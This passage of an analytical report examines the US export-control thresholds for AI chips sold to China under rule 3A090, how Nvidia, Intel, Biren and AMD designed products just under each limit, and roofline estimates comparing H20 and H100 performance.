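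Density also depends on die area, so a chipmaker can lower it by enlarging the die without reducing the chip's processing performance. Enlarging the die of the chip with a TPP of 1,650 from 250 to 520 square millimetres moves it from the licence tier to no control. The added area could hold larger caches, which would make the chip more useful, or be left empty. A larger die costs more to make because fewer fit on each silicon wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect.

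BIS counts "all die area" of a non-planar logic die, and its definition makes no exception for empty or unused parts, so adding blank silicon to such a die would lower its performance density. A week after BIS released the rule, Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia could not get round the density limit this way "because the regulation accounts for that". Their prediction holds for planar dies and memory, whose area does not count.

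The cheapest method is to take a large die that the maker already produces and switch off about half of its arithmetic circuits. The TPP falls by half, but the counted area stays the same because the disabled circuits are still on the die. In the table, the large chip's density drops from 6.60 to 3.19, and the chip needs neither a licence nor a notification. It keeps its full memory system and all its links, which the October 2023 rule does not limit. Patel and colleagues had written that Nvidia had no way to game the rules "even with a brand-new clean sheet design" and would have to go back to something like the V100. They were right that designers could no longer provide high arithmetic throughput, but a chip can be useful for other reasons.

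### The exemption for chips outside data centres

In Note 2 to the entry, BIS exempted chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. Either designing or marketing a chip for data centres disqualifies it, so a gaming chip advertised to data centres is not exempt.

According to CSET, BIS and companies' lawyers would judge whether a chip is a data-centre product by looking for features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and by reading the maker's press releases and data sheets to see whom it was selling to. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres would have a density of 7.5. As a data-centre product, it would need a licence for export to China, which BIS would presumably refuse. As a gaming card without such features, it would need no licence under 3A090, even if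 its arithmetic circuits were identical.

BIS said it wanted to prevent the new limits from covering more and more non-data-centre chips over time. The exemption only partly achieves this, because its limit is fixed at 4,800 while gaming cards get faster. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was already above 4,800 when BIS published the rule. A gaming chip above that limit falls under paragraph a, but the seller can still use the notification route, which has no upper limit on TPP. CSET concludes that a chip outside the data-centre category never needs a regular licence under these controls, however powerful it is.

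BIS seems to have known that the wording was loose. It asked for comments on how to define more precisely which chips are "not designed or marketed" for data centres, and how to narrow the limits to chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems.

### Notified Advanced Computing

The notification route is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). It covers data-centre chips in paragraph b, non-data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and computers that contain these chips. The seller needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS through its online filing system at least 25 calendar days before the first export to China. BIS then reviews the sale with the other export control agencies. On the 25th day, BIS uses its tracking system either to issue a confirmation number, which the seller enters in its export declaration, or to inform the seller that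 it cannot use the exception. NAC does not cover military buyers or uses, or sales that need a licence because the customer is on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 3,000 NAC notifications a year, but only 200 extra licence applications from the rule's other changes. Its press release described a notification requirement for chips "just below the restricted threshold". On the podcast ChinaTalk, the host Jordan Schneider described NAC as an extra requirement for companies whose chips come close to the limit, as Nvidia's H800 had done.

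BIS could still require a licence for an eligible chip, depending on the type of item, the quantity and the buyer, according to a note on the legal news site JD Supra. Morgan Lewis reported that BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips because eligibility would vary with the end user, the use and the volume. CSET calls NAC an "expedited license" for sales to China and says that nobody outside the government knew the standard of review.

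This restores some of the discretion BIS gave up by publishing numerical thresholds. A company that designs a chip for paragraph b cannot be sure of selling it, because BIS may accept the first customer and object to a later one. But a chip just below that tier, with a TPP of 2,390 and a density of 3.19, needs no notification under 3A090, and its maker knows this before starting production. NAC therefore makes it safer to aim well below the main threshold, and companies can still design chips to fall just under the lower one.

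### The corrections of April 2024

On 4 April 2024, BIS (2024) published corrections to the October 2023 rule. Most were procedural, and the formulas and thresholds in 3A090 stayed the same.

BIS split the exception into two. NAC now covers exports to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, wherever the buyer is located. A second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers sales to certain other countries and transfers within a country, and requires no notification. CSET had read the original rule as allowing a seller to send an RTX 4090 to a Vietnamese subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu without notifying BIS. The corrected text requires the seller to notify BIS.

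A notification must now state the chip's TPP and performance density and include a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designs and markets the chip. This gives BIS the evidence for all three criteria before a sale. One notification can cover several shipments of the same item to the same customer, up to the quantity and value it states. The quantity and value can be estimates, but the seller needs a purchase order before each shipment. BIS also listed the events that stop the 25-day clock: a lapse in government funding, a catastrophe such as extreme weather, or a computer failure lasting several days.

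Two of the corrections fixed errors in how 3A090 connects with the rest of the control list. The entry for computers that contain controlled chips, 4A090, had a paragraph for the stronger tier, but BIS had mistakenly left the matching paragraph for the weaker tier blank. BIS also removed references to a "Note 4" that it had deleted while drafting the rule.

Another error could in principle have let exporters avoid some licence requirements by putting a controlled chip in a computer. In October 2023 BIS had created new sub-paragraphs, marked ".z", for products in other entries that reach the limits of 3A090 or 4A090. Some computers already needed a licence for every country except Canada, but any of these that contained a 3A090 chip moved into the new sub-paragraph, where the licence requirement covered far fewer countries. BIS restored the older requirements and gave this loophole as one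 of its reasons.

BIS also softened its licensing policy for some of the less sensitive items. When a sale of paragraph b chips or powerful gaming chips needed a licence under certain end-use controls, BIS would now review the application case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial. The stricter policy still applied to data-centre chips in paragraph a.

The tiers outlasted several later changes to the licensing rules. In June 2026 an exporter asked BIS whether its new guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies covered only ".a" chips and computers. BIS answered in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covered 3A090.a chips and every other advanced computing item that contains one.

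## Chips designed just under the limits

Nvidia released new chips for China after each rule. Under the October 2022 limits it sold the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as its best chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Under the October 2023 limits it offered the H20, L20 and L2 for data centres and the RTX 4090 D for gamers. Intel, AMD and the Chinese AI chip designer Biren also adapted products to the limits.

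| Chip | Date | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Nov 2022 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | 600 GB/s |
| H800 | Early 2023 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | 600 GB/s |
| Gaudi 2, China version | July 2023 | About 6,900 | Unknown | Unknown | 525 | 2.45 | 600 GB/s |
| BR100, revised | Autumn 2022 | About 16,400 | 1,074 | 15.3 | 576 with PCIe | 1.6 | 600 GB/s |
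| H20 | Nov 2023 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | TPP 2,400 |
| L20 | Nov 2023 | About 1,910 | 609 | 3.1 | PCIe only | 0.9 | Density 3.2 |
| L2 | Nov 2023 | About 1,540 | About 295 | 5.2 | PCIe only | 0.3 | TPP 1,600 |
| RTX 4090 D | Dec 2023 | About 4,710 | 609 | 7.7 | PCIe only | 1.0 | TPP 4,800, outside data centres |

BIS did not limit density in 2022, so the densities of the first four chips are there only for comparison.

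Manufacturers' documents support some of these figures better than others. The A800's speeds and bandwidths come from Lenovo Press's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a server maker's product guide. The H800 row combines NVIDIA's H100 data sheet with the reductions that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, describes in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The die areas of the A100 and H100 appear in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

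The H20's specifications are harder to check. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer could find them only on unofficial websites and was told to contact the sales team. Most figures for the H20, L20 and L2 trace back to specifications that the trade press published in November 2023. The rows for Intel, Biren and the RTX 4090 D combine the makers' advertised peak speeds with press reports of how the makers modified the chips, and are less certain than the A800's.

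Lenovo's guide wrongly lists 8,192 arithmetic cores for the A800. That is the number on a full die with all 128 processor blocks working, but the peak speeds in the guide match a chip with 108 working blocks.

### Slower links under the 2022 limits

According to Lenovo Press, the A800 differs from the A100 only in its NVLink speed, which is 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The A800 has the same Total Processing Performance score as the A100, 4,992, so it avoided the licence requirement only because its bandwidth was below the rule's threshold.

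The new speed equals the combined speed of eight of the A100's 12 links. Removing two links would have been enough to comply, and it is unclear why Nvidia removed the equivalent of four.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune, that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed that test. The point about programming addresses BIS's wording, which counted any transfer rate a chip was "programmable to have". The spokesperson also said that production had begun in the third quarter. If this means the calendar quarter, Nvidia was making the A800 before BIS published the October 2022 rule. That is plausible, because the government had already told Nvidia in its letter of 26 August what it would measure.

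The H800 was likewise an H100 with slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that NVLink on DeepSeek's H800s runs at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The H800 kept the H100's speed at the arithmetic that matters for AI, about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia could therefore sell China a chip with more than three times the arithmetic speed of the A100, the chip on which BIS had based the limit.

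Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, and DeepSeek's engineers give regulatory compliance as the reason for both cuts. The limits in 3A090 did not require this one, because they applied to the number format with the highest score, and the 64-bit score was far lower. The separate rule on supercomputers is a more likely explanation. An H100 can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 1,500 of them reach the 100 petaflops at which BIS called a system a supercomputer. With slower 64-bit arithmetic, a buyer could install far more chips before reaching that figure. However, BIS's definition also included systems with 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic, and the cut did not help buyers stay below that threshold.

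Intel's Gaudi 2 is an example of how closely some makers designed to the limit. The standard chip has 24 Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits a second, which total 600 gigabytes a second counting both directions, exactly the limit. In July 2023 Intel launched a version for China with 21 ports, or 525 gigabytes a second. If the chip's PCIe connection, at 64 gigabytes a second, also counts toward the limit, 21 is the most ports Intel could have kept, because the total is 589 gigabytes a second and a 22nd port would have raised it to 614.

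The foreign direct product rule applied to chips designed by Biren, a Chinese company, because it relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. In autumn 2022 Biren reportedly lowered the BR100's advertised transfer rate from 640 gigabytes a second to 576. The original figure consisted of eight links of 64 gigabytes a second each, plus 128 for PCIe, and the new one matches the loss of one link. Without PCIe, the original total would have been 512, and the chip would have needed no change. Biren therefore seems, like Intel, to have read "over all inputs and outputs" as including PCIe, a point that BIS's technical notes had left open.

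Biren's change did not protect it for long. In October 2023 BIS added the company to the Entity List, after which the specifications of its chips mattered much less.

AMD could rely on its older MI100, whose peak of about 185 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives it a score of roughly 2,950, well below the limit of 4,800.

The A800 and H800 lasted about a year. Lenovo marked the A800 as withdrawn on 26 October 2023, the day after BIS published the October 2023 rule. In February 2024, Fortune reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "immediately paused" and then "reset" what it offered in China.

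### The H20, step by step

BIS announced the new limits on 17 October 2023. On 9 November, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three replacement chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. The H20 was then delayed until early 2024, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*.

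The H20 was the most powerful of the three. Calculating its legal status takes four steps.

Wccftech and *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a study of how to run language models on H20s, both give the H20's peak speed as 296 trillion operations a second. Wccftech took this to be a 16-bit speed for sparse calculations, while the study compares it with the H100's dense 8-bit speed. Either way, the H20's dense 16-bit speed is 148 trillion operations a second, because going from sparse to dense calculations halves the speed, and so does going from 8 bits to 16.

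BIS counts 148 trillion operations as 74 trillion multiply-accumulates, so the TPP is 2 × 74 × 16, or 2,368. The 8-bit calculation, 296 × 8, gives the same result.

The H20 uses the same die as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres. Dividing the H20's Total Processing Performance of 2,368 by that area gives a performance density of 2.91. Wccftech's figures of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100 match this method, although the site describes them as TFLOPs per die.

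A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 2,400 is not controlled if its performance density is below 3.2. The H20 meets both conditions, so 3A090 does not require Nvidia to get a licence or file a notification to sell it.

For this die, the TPP limit is tighter than the density limit. At a density of 3.2, its 814 square millimetres would allow a TPP of about 2,600. But once TPP reaches 2,400, the density must be below 1.6, which a single die of this size cannot achieve at that TPP. If Nvidia had set the H20's speed at 150 trillion operations a second instead of 148, its TPP would have been exactly 2,400 and every sale to China would have required a notification.

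The main licence threshold of 4,800 is about twice the H20's TPP, but the limit that determined the chip's design is only 1.3% above it. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt softens stance on Nvidia selling AI GPUs to China* described the H20's performance as "significantly below" the American restrictions, which is true of the main threshold but not of the limit that determined the design.

The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, but Nvidia kept or improved other parts of the design. Guru3D gives the H20's NVLink speed as 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's and more than twice that of the A800 and H800. Guru3D could not verify the specifications at the time, but they agree with later accounts. The H20 has 4.0 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, up from the H100's 3.35, and 96 gigabytes of memory, up from 80.

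BIS had replaced a restriction on interconnect speed with one on processing performance. The H800 had full processing performance but slow interconnects, while the H20 had fast interconnects and fast memory but low processing performance.

### The L20, L2 and RTX 4090 D

Nvidia designed each of its other chips for the 2023 limits to fall just under a different threshold. It intended the L20 and L2, add-in cards for ordinary servers, to replace its L40 and L4, according to Wccftech's *US Commerce Secretary Calls NVIDIA A “Good Partner”*.

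The L20 uses the AD102 die, which has an area of 609 square millimetres. TechPowerUp lists 11,776 active shading units (small arithmetic circuits) out of the 18,432 on the die. The card's reported peak of about 119.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14. A die of this size reaches the density limit of 3.2 at a TPP of about 1,949, well below 2,400. A data-centre card using this die would therefore have needed a licence anywhere near a TPP of 4,800, although Guru3D wrote that Nvidia had adjusted the L20 to that threshold.

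The L2 has a much smaller die than the H20, so it could not reach a low density without losing most of its speed. Nvidia instead kept its TPP below 1,600, where density does not matter. The L2 is therefore not controlled at all, even though its density of 5.2 is nearly twice the H20's. Its TPP is about a fifth lower than that of the L4, the card it replaced. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 on a die of some 295 square millimetres, and its density of 6.6 puts it in the strictest tier, for which BIS requires a licence.

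The RTX 4090 D is a version of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card with 14 of the original 128 processor blocks switched off. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, which, as 3DTested noted, only just exceeded the limit. Switching off the blocks lowers the TPP to about 4,710 and brings the card within the exemption for chips outside data centres. At the same clock speed, Nvidia could have kept two more blocks and stayed under the limit, with a TPP of about 4,790.

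The RTX 4090 D and the L20 use the same die. The RTX 4090 D has about two and a half times the TPP of the L20, yet neither needs a licence under 3A090. The L20 has features that data centres want, such as 48 gigabytes of error-correcting memory against 24 on the gaming card, but the rules treat the two cards differently because of their product category. Nvidia was also preparing a workstation card for China, the RTX 5880, to replace its RTX 6000 Ada.

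### AMD's accelerators for China

AMD had more trouble with the 2023 limits. It designed a weaker version of its MI300 accelerator for China, but press reports in March 2024 said American officials had told the company it would still need a licence. AMD later sold another version, the MI308, until the government extended its licence requirements in April 2025.

AMD has published little about either chip, so outsiders cannot reliably calculate their TPP and performance density. It is also unclear from the reports whether the first chip exceeded a licence threshold or fell into the notification tier, where BIS can require a licence for a particular sale.

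AMD had one advantage over Nvidia, a larger counted die area. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists the MI300X as a package of several dies made in 5- and 6-nanometre processes. Both processes use non-planar transistors, so all the logic dies count towards the area, including those that mainly move data. A package with 2,400 square millimetres of counted silicon would reach a density of 1.6 only at a TPP of 3,840, well above what Nvidia could offer on one die. It is unknown whether AMD used this advantage.

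### What the designers changed

Most of these products are existing chips with parts disabled. Nvidia disabled links on the A800 and H800, and arithmetic circuits on the RTX 4090 D and L20. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the silicon in the A800 and H800 as "basically identical" to that in the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere. Disabling parts of a chip is quick because the factory can keep making the same die. Disabling arithmetic circuits also lowers performance density, because BIS still counts their area. A new die takes many months to design and produce, so if Nvidia had started one in response to the rule, it could hardly have had samples in November 2023.

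Removing a part is rarer. Intel's China version of the Gaudi 2 comes closest, since the card has three fewer ports, but Intel may have left those ports unconnected on the same silicon. The result is the same for the buyer either way, and the distinction would matter to BIS only if someone could turn the missing ports back on.

With the H20, Nvidia went further than either method and changed the balance between arithmetic and memory. The H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The H20 can do 74, according to *Think Before You Grid-Search*. This greatly slows programs that need the arithmetic but has little effect on those that spend most of their time waiting for memory. Patel, Nishball and Xie estimated that one of the new chips would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

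The RTX 4090 D's exemption also depends partly on how Nvidia markets it. The A800 and H800 had slower links, and their new names had no legal effect. Fortune (2023) understated the change when it called the chips a "clever tweak" followed by "a fresh label for the Chinese market".

### What specifications can reveal about intent

A chip can be below a limit without any design effort. Nvidia released the V100 in 2017, years before the limits existed, and it would still be free of control as a data-centre chip. Its TPP of 2,000 is 17% below the threshold of 2,400. The chips that Nvidia introduced after the October 2023 rule are much closer:

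| Chip | Measured figure | Nearest limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density 3.14 | 3.2 | 1.9% |
| RTX 4090 D | TPP 4,707 | 4,800 | 1.9% |
| L2 | TPP 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |

Four chips for the same market came within about ten weeks of the rule, each within 4% of a different threshold. One margin that narrow could be chance, but four are not plausible unless the chips were designed with the rule in mind. Patel, Nishball and Xie describe the chips as "perfectly straddling the line".

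However, a chip well below the limit may still have been designed to meet it. The A800's total bandwidth, including PCIe, was 23% below the limit, and Nvidia said that it had built the chip to pass. Company statements are better evidence of intent than specifications. In its annual report, as quoted by KION, Nvidia warned investors that after a further change in the rules it "may be unable to develop replacement products not subject to the licensing requirements". The warning implies that Nvidia made such products and that its business in China depended on them.

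The figures are not enough to establish the motive behind the design. A company anxious to obey the law and one trying to undermine it would both choose a TPP a little below 2,400, because customers pay for more speed. The H20's faster memory also does not prove that Nvidia was trying to compensate for the lost arithmetic speed. Some of the improvement may have been ordinary progress between products, since the H200, which Nvidia was preparing at the same time for customers elsewhere, has even faster memory, at 4.8 terabytes a second.

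### Compliance or gaming

On 2 December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, who oversaw BIS, criticised Nvidia by name at a defence conference in California. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". Martin (2023) reported the remark in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* and noted that Nvidia had by then designed three more chips for China. Raimondo also asked Congress for more money for BIS, comparing its $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets.

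Raimondo criticized the method as much as she criticized Nvidia. "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line," she said, according to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*. She wanted a continuing discussion in which the government made its intentions clear and companies followed them. Her example was that a chip should contain "no AI special sauce".

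Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidance" and working on data-centre products that complied. Compliance is the chipmakers' main defence. BIS published numbers so that exporters could classify their own products, and a company that reads a limit of 2,400 can reasonably conclude that it may sell a chip rated at 2,368. It also has a duty to its shareholders to sell what is legal. As much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had come from China, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that Chinese suppliers were eager to replace Nvidia if its chips became uncompetitive.

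A standard such as "no AI special sauce" would be hard to comply with, because any chip that multiplies tables of numbers quickly is useful for AI. Nvidia's engineers could not calculate whether a design met it, so BIS would have to judge each chip. But Raimondo's approach would have had one advantage. If officials had already told a company that the aim was to restrict training, it could not have defended the H800 by pointing to the chip's link speed.

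Nine days after her speech, Raimondo was more conciliatory. She told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most of them would be for commercial use, as Cyprus Mail (2023) reported. But she said the government could not allow the sale of the most sophisticated chips with the highest processing power, which would let China train its most advanced models. She added that Huang had told her Nvidia did not want to break the rules and had asked her to tell the company what they were.

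Journalists treated this as a softer position, but the two statements also imply different limits. A limit on any chip that lets China do AI would block the H20 and nearly every other data-centre accelerator, while a limit on only the chips with the highest processing power would easily allow the H20. BIS's rule was closer to the second statement, and a chipmaker could hardly have designed a product to satisfy both.

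A company games a measure when it lowers the measured figure without giving up much of what the regulator wanted to restrict. By that standard, the A800 and H800 are strong cases of gaming, because they kept all the arithmetic performance that 3A090 counted. Nvidia broke no rule, but BIS did not get the restriction it had intended.

The H20 is a weaker case, because Nvidia had to give up most of the arithmetic to get below the limit. Supporters of the 2023 rule can point to the resulting gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, Nvidia's best chip in their data, with the most powerful chips Nvidia could export under each set of limits. The B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best exportable chip under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times that of the H20, the best under the later limits. The B300 also offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar. A Chinese customer could make up the difference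 with more H20s, but would have to pay for, house and power them.

This argument depends on TPP being a good measure of a chip's usefulness for AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the controls they examined ignored a chip's memory size and bandwidth, which matter a great deal for AI. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) go further and call performance thresholds a "whack-a-mole" approach that companies can defeat with more efficient software. They cite evidence that a Chinese company trained a large model on H20s. However, they describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, which does not fit the specifications. Its peak arithmetic performance is about 15% of the H100's. With three-quarters, the H20 would have a TPP of nearly 12,000, and Nvidia could not have sold it in China without a licence.

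Raimondo's threat to act "the very next day" also proved difficult to carry out. BIS had needed a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in February 2024 that the company was shipping alternatives that needed no licence. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

Lowering the TPP limit would have been an awkward way to stop the H20, because its TPP is only 18% higher than the V100's. The H20 has more than four times the V100's memory bandwidth and three times its NVLink speed, but the October 2023 rule limited neither.

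## Engineering evidence on what the two measures predict

The October 2023 rule left out memory bandwidth. Whether that matters depends on what the buyer will use the chip for. Engineers estimate the effect with the roofline model, a short calculation that needs only two figures from the chip's data sheet.

### The roofline

A chip running an AI model has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Which one is slower depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches:

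speed = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph of speed against intensity, which slopes upwards and then goes flat. The line goes flat at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak speed divided by memory bandwidth. For 8-bit numbers, the ridge point is about 590 operations per byte for the H100 and 74 for the H20.

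On tasks with fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory speed limits both chips, and the H20 is faster because its memory is faster. The two chips are equally fast at about 88 operations per byte. Above 590, arithmetic speed limits both, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, which matches the ratio of their TPP scores.

TPP gives the height of the flat part of the line and says nothing about the slope.

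### A 70-billion-parameter model on two chips

The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example has 70 billion parameters, or weights, of 8 bits each. It fits in the memory of one H100 (80 gigabytes) or one H20 (96 gigabytes). Processing each token (a word or part of a word) takes two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations.

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens. The chip can process the tokens together, so it fetches each weight roughly once and uses it 8,000 times. The prompt requires 1,120 trillion operations, which take the H100 0.57 seconds and the H20 3.8 seconds at peak speed. Fetching the weights takes only about 0.02 seconds on either chip, so the H100 is 6.7 times as fast, the ratio that TPP predicts.

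Writing the answer is different because the model must finish each token before starting the next, so for a single user the chip fetches all 70 gigabytes for every token. This takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100, at 3.35 terabytes a second, and 17.5 milliseconds on the H20, at 4.0 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H20 writes 57 tokens a second and the H100 writes 48.

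If the answer is 1,000 tokens long, the whole exchange takes 21.5 seconds on the H100 and 21.3 on the H20. The user would not notice the difference, even though the H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

### Serving many users

Few companies give each user a whole chip, and sharing each reading of the weights among several users raises the arithmetic intensity. The table gives the total output of each chip in tokens per second, counting only the weights and the arithmetic:

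| Users served together | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 16 | 766 | 914 |
| 32 | 1,531 | 1,829 |
| 64 | 3,063 | 2,114 |
| 128 | 6,126 | 2,114 |
| 300 | 14,136 | 2,114 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, and each additional user only slows the others. The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users and reaches its own limit at about 295, where its lead is again 6.7 to 1.

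Memory capacity also limits how many users a chip can serve at once, because the chip has to store intermediate results for each conversation, called the KV cache. If each user's cache takes 0.3 gigabytes, the 10 gigabytes left on the H100 after storing the weights have room for 33 users, while the 26 gigabytes left on the H20 have room for 86. A single H100 would therefore run out of memory before it overtook the H20. Operators avoid this by spreading a model over several chips, so the weights take up less memory on each. The chip must also read the caches for every token, so long conversations favour the chip with faster memory.

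Serving many users at once makes each token much cheaper. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) calculates the cost of running DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, on H100s. Eight chips serving about sixteen users produce a million tokens for about $21. On a cluster of 96 chips serving far more users, the same output costs $0.26. A large chatbot company therefore has a strong financial incentive to work near the bottom of the table, where TPP is a fair guide. The H20's advantage is greatest for customers who have few users or want very fast answers.

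Training resembles reading a prompt, because the computer processes many tokens at once. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank IFP, says that processing speed usually limits training and memory bandwidth usually limits inference. BIS wrote the 2023 limits with training in mind, so processing speed was a sensible measure for its stated purpose. But training now overlaps with inference. Developers train models partly by having them write many answers and rewarding the good ones, and most of that work is writing token by token. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese developer StepFun, lists faster training of this kind among the reasons for making output cheaper.

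### What benchmarks of the H20 show

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs H20s at very large scale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, describe how its engineers tuned them for DeepSeek-R1. The nearest published comparison is LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from a group that develops open-source software for running models. Both give results for a server with eight chips:

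| | Eight H20s | Eight H100s | H100 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens read per second | 16,500 | 52,300 | 3.2 times |
| Answer tokens written per second | 5,700 | 22,300 | 3.9 times |
| TPP per chip | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 0.84 times |

The TPP ratio correctly predicts which chip performs better on both tasks but overstates the lead by a factor of about two, while the bandwidth ratio predicts the wrong chip. The comparison is rough because the H20 test used 4,096-token prompts and the H100 test used 2,000-token prompts, and the H20 engineers had several more months to improve their software.

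The H20's output levelled off much as the roofline predicts. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of users per chip by 50%, from 32 to 48, output rose 6%, from 675 tokens a second to 714. They attribute the levelling-off to communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

The pattern reverses for a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compares a server of eight H20s, a later version with 141 gigabytes of memory per chip, with a published result for Nvidia's B300. In the number formats each chip used, the B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak operations per second and 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. The B300 generated 383.7 tokens a second, 1.42 times the H20's 271. The difference in bandwidth predicted this lead fairly well, but the difference in peak operations hardly predicted it at all. The H20 figure is the best of four prompt lengths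 and comes from engineers who had worked hard to tune that chip, so a B300 tuned with the same care might lead by more.

Under the 2023 limits, Nvidia could improve the H20's memory as much as it liked without changing the chip's legal status. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) lists a later version, the H20-3e, with the same 16-bit speed as the original, 148 trillion operations a second, but a higher memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. Its TPP is still 2,368, and its performance density is also unchanged if the die is the same size.

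The H100 and H200 make an even cleaner comparison because both measures are identical for the two chips. IFP notes that each contains one die of the same design and that they do arithmetic at the same speed. The H200 has about 40% more memory bandwidth and much more memory, and Nvidia says it can run language models up to twice as fast as the H100. Nvidia has an interest in that figure, but a plausible explanation is that a 70-billion-parameter model leaves little room on an H100 for users' caches.

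Arithmetic speed is also growing faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues examined Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. Among the best chips, peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows by a factor of 11 in five years and bandwidth by a factor of less than 3. They calculate that the B300's TPP is 23.6 times the H20's. The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the original H20, so the TPP gap describes the difference in training power much better than the difference in speed a single user would see.

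### Peak speed and achieved speed

Both lines of the roofline are upper bounds, and real programs fall short of them by different amounts on different chips. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, with one user at a time. In the main test, the small L4 card reached about 81% of the speed its memory bandwidth allowed, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast.

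The H100 runs slower than its bandwidth allows, and Chen attributes this to a delay each time the server's main processor sends the GPU another small job. To test this, Chen had each GPU replay the whole sequence of jobs from a single command, which made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. The delay does slow the H100, but the H100 still ran at well under half the speed its bandwidth allowed, so the delay Chen removed can explain only part of the shortfall.

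Other measurements also show a large shortfall. *RPU* (2026) found that the H100 used 32% of its peak memory bandwidth when several chips shared the work of generating answers. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026), a program that only read data reached 93–95% of the H200's advertised bandwidth, so the memory itself is not the cause. Delays of this kind would matter less in the worked example above than in Chen's tests, because its model is about ten times larger and each token takes longer anyway.

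Small jobs can also leave much of a large chip idle. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the L40S, a cheaper card with less than half the H100's memory bandwidth, matched or beat the H100 on four of five matrix multiplications. The H100 was faster only on the fifth, which was large enough to occupy all its circuits. Neither TPP nor memory bandwidth would have predicted these results.

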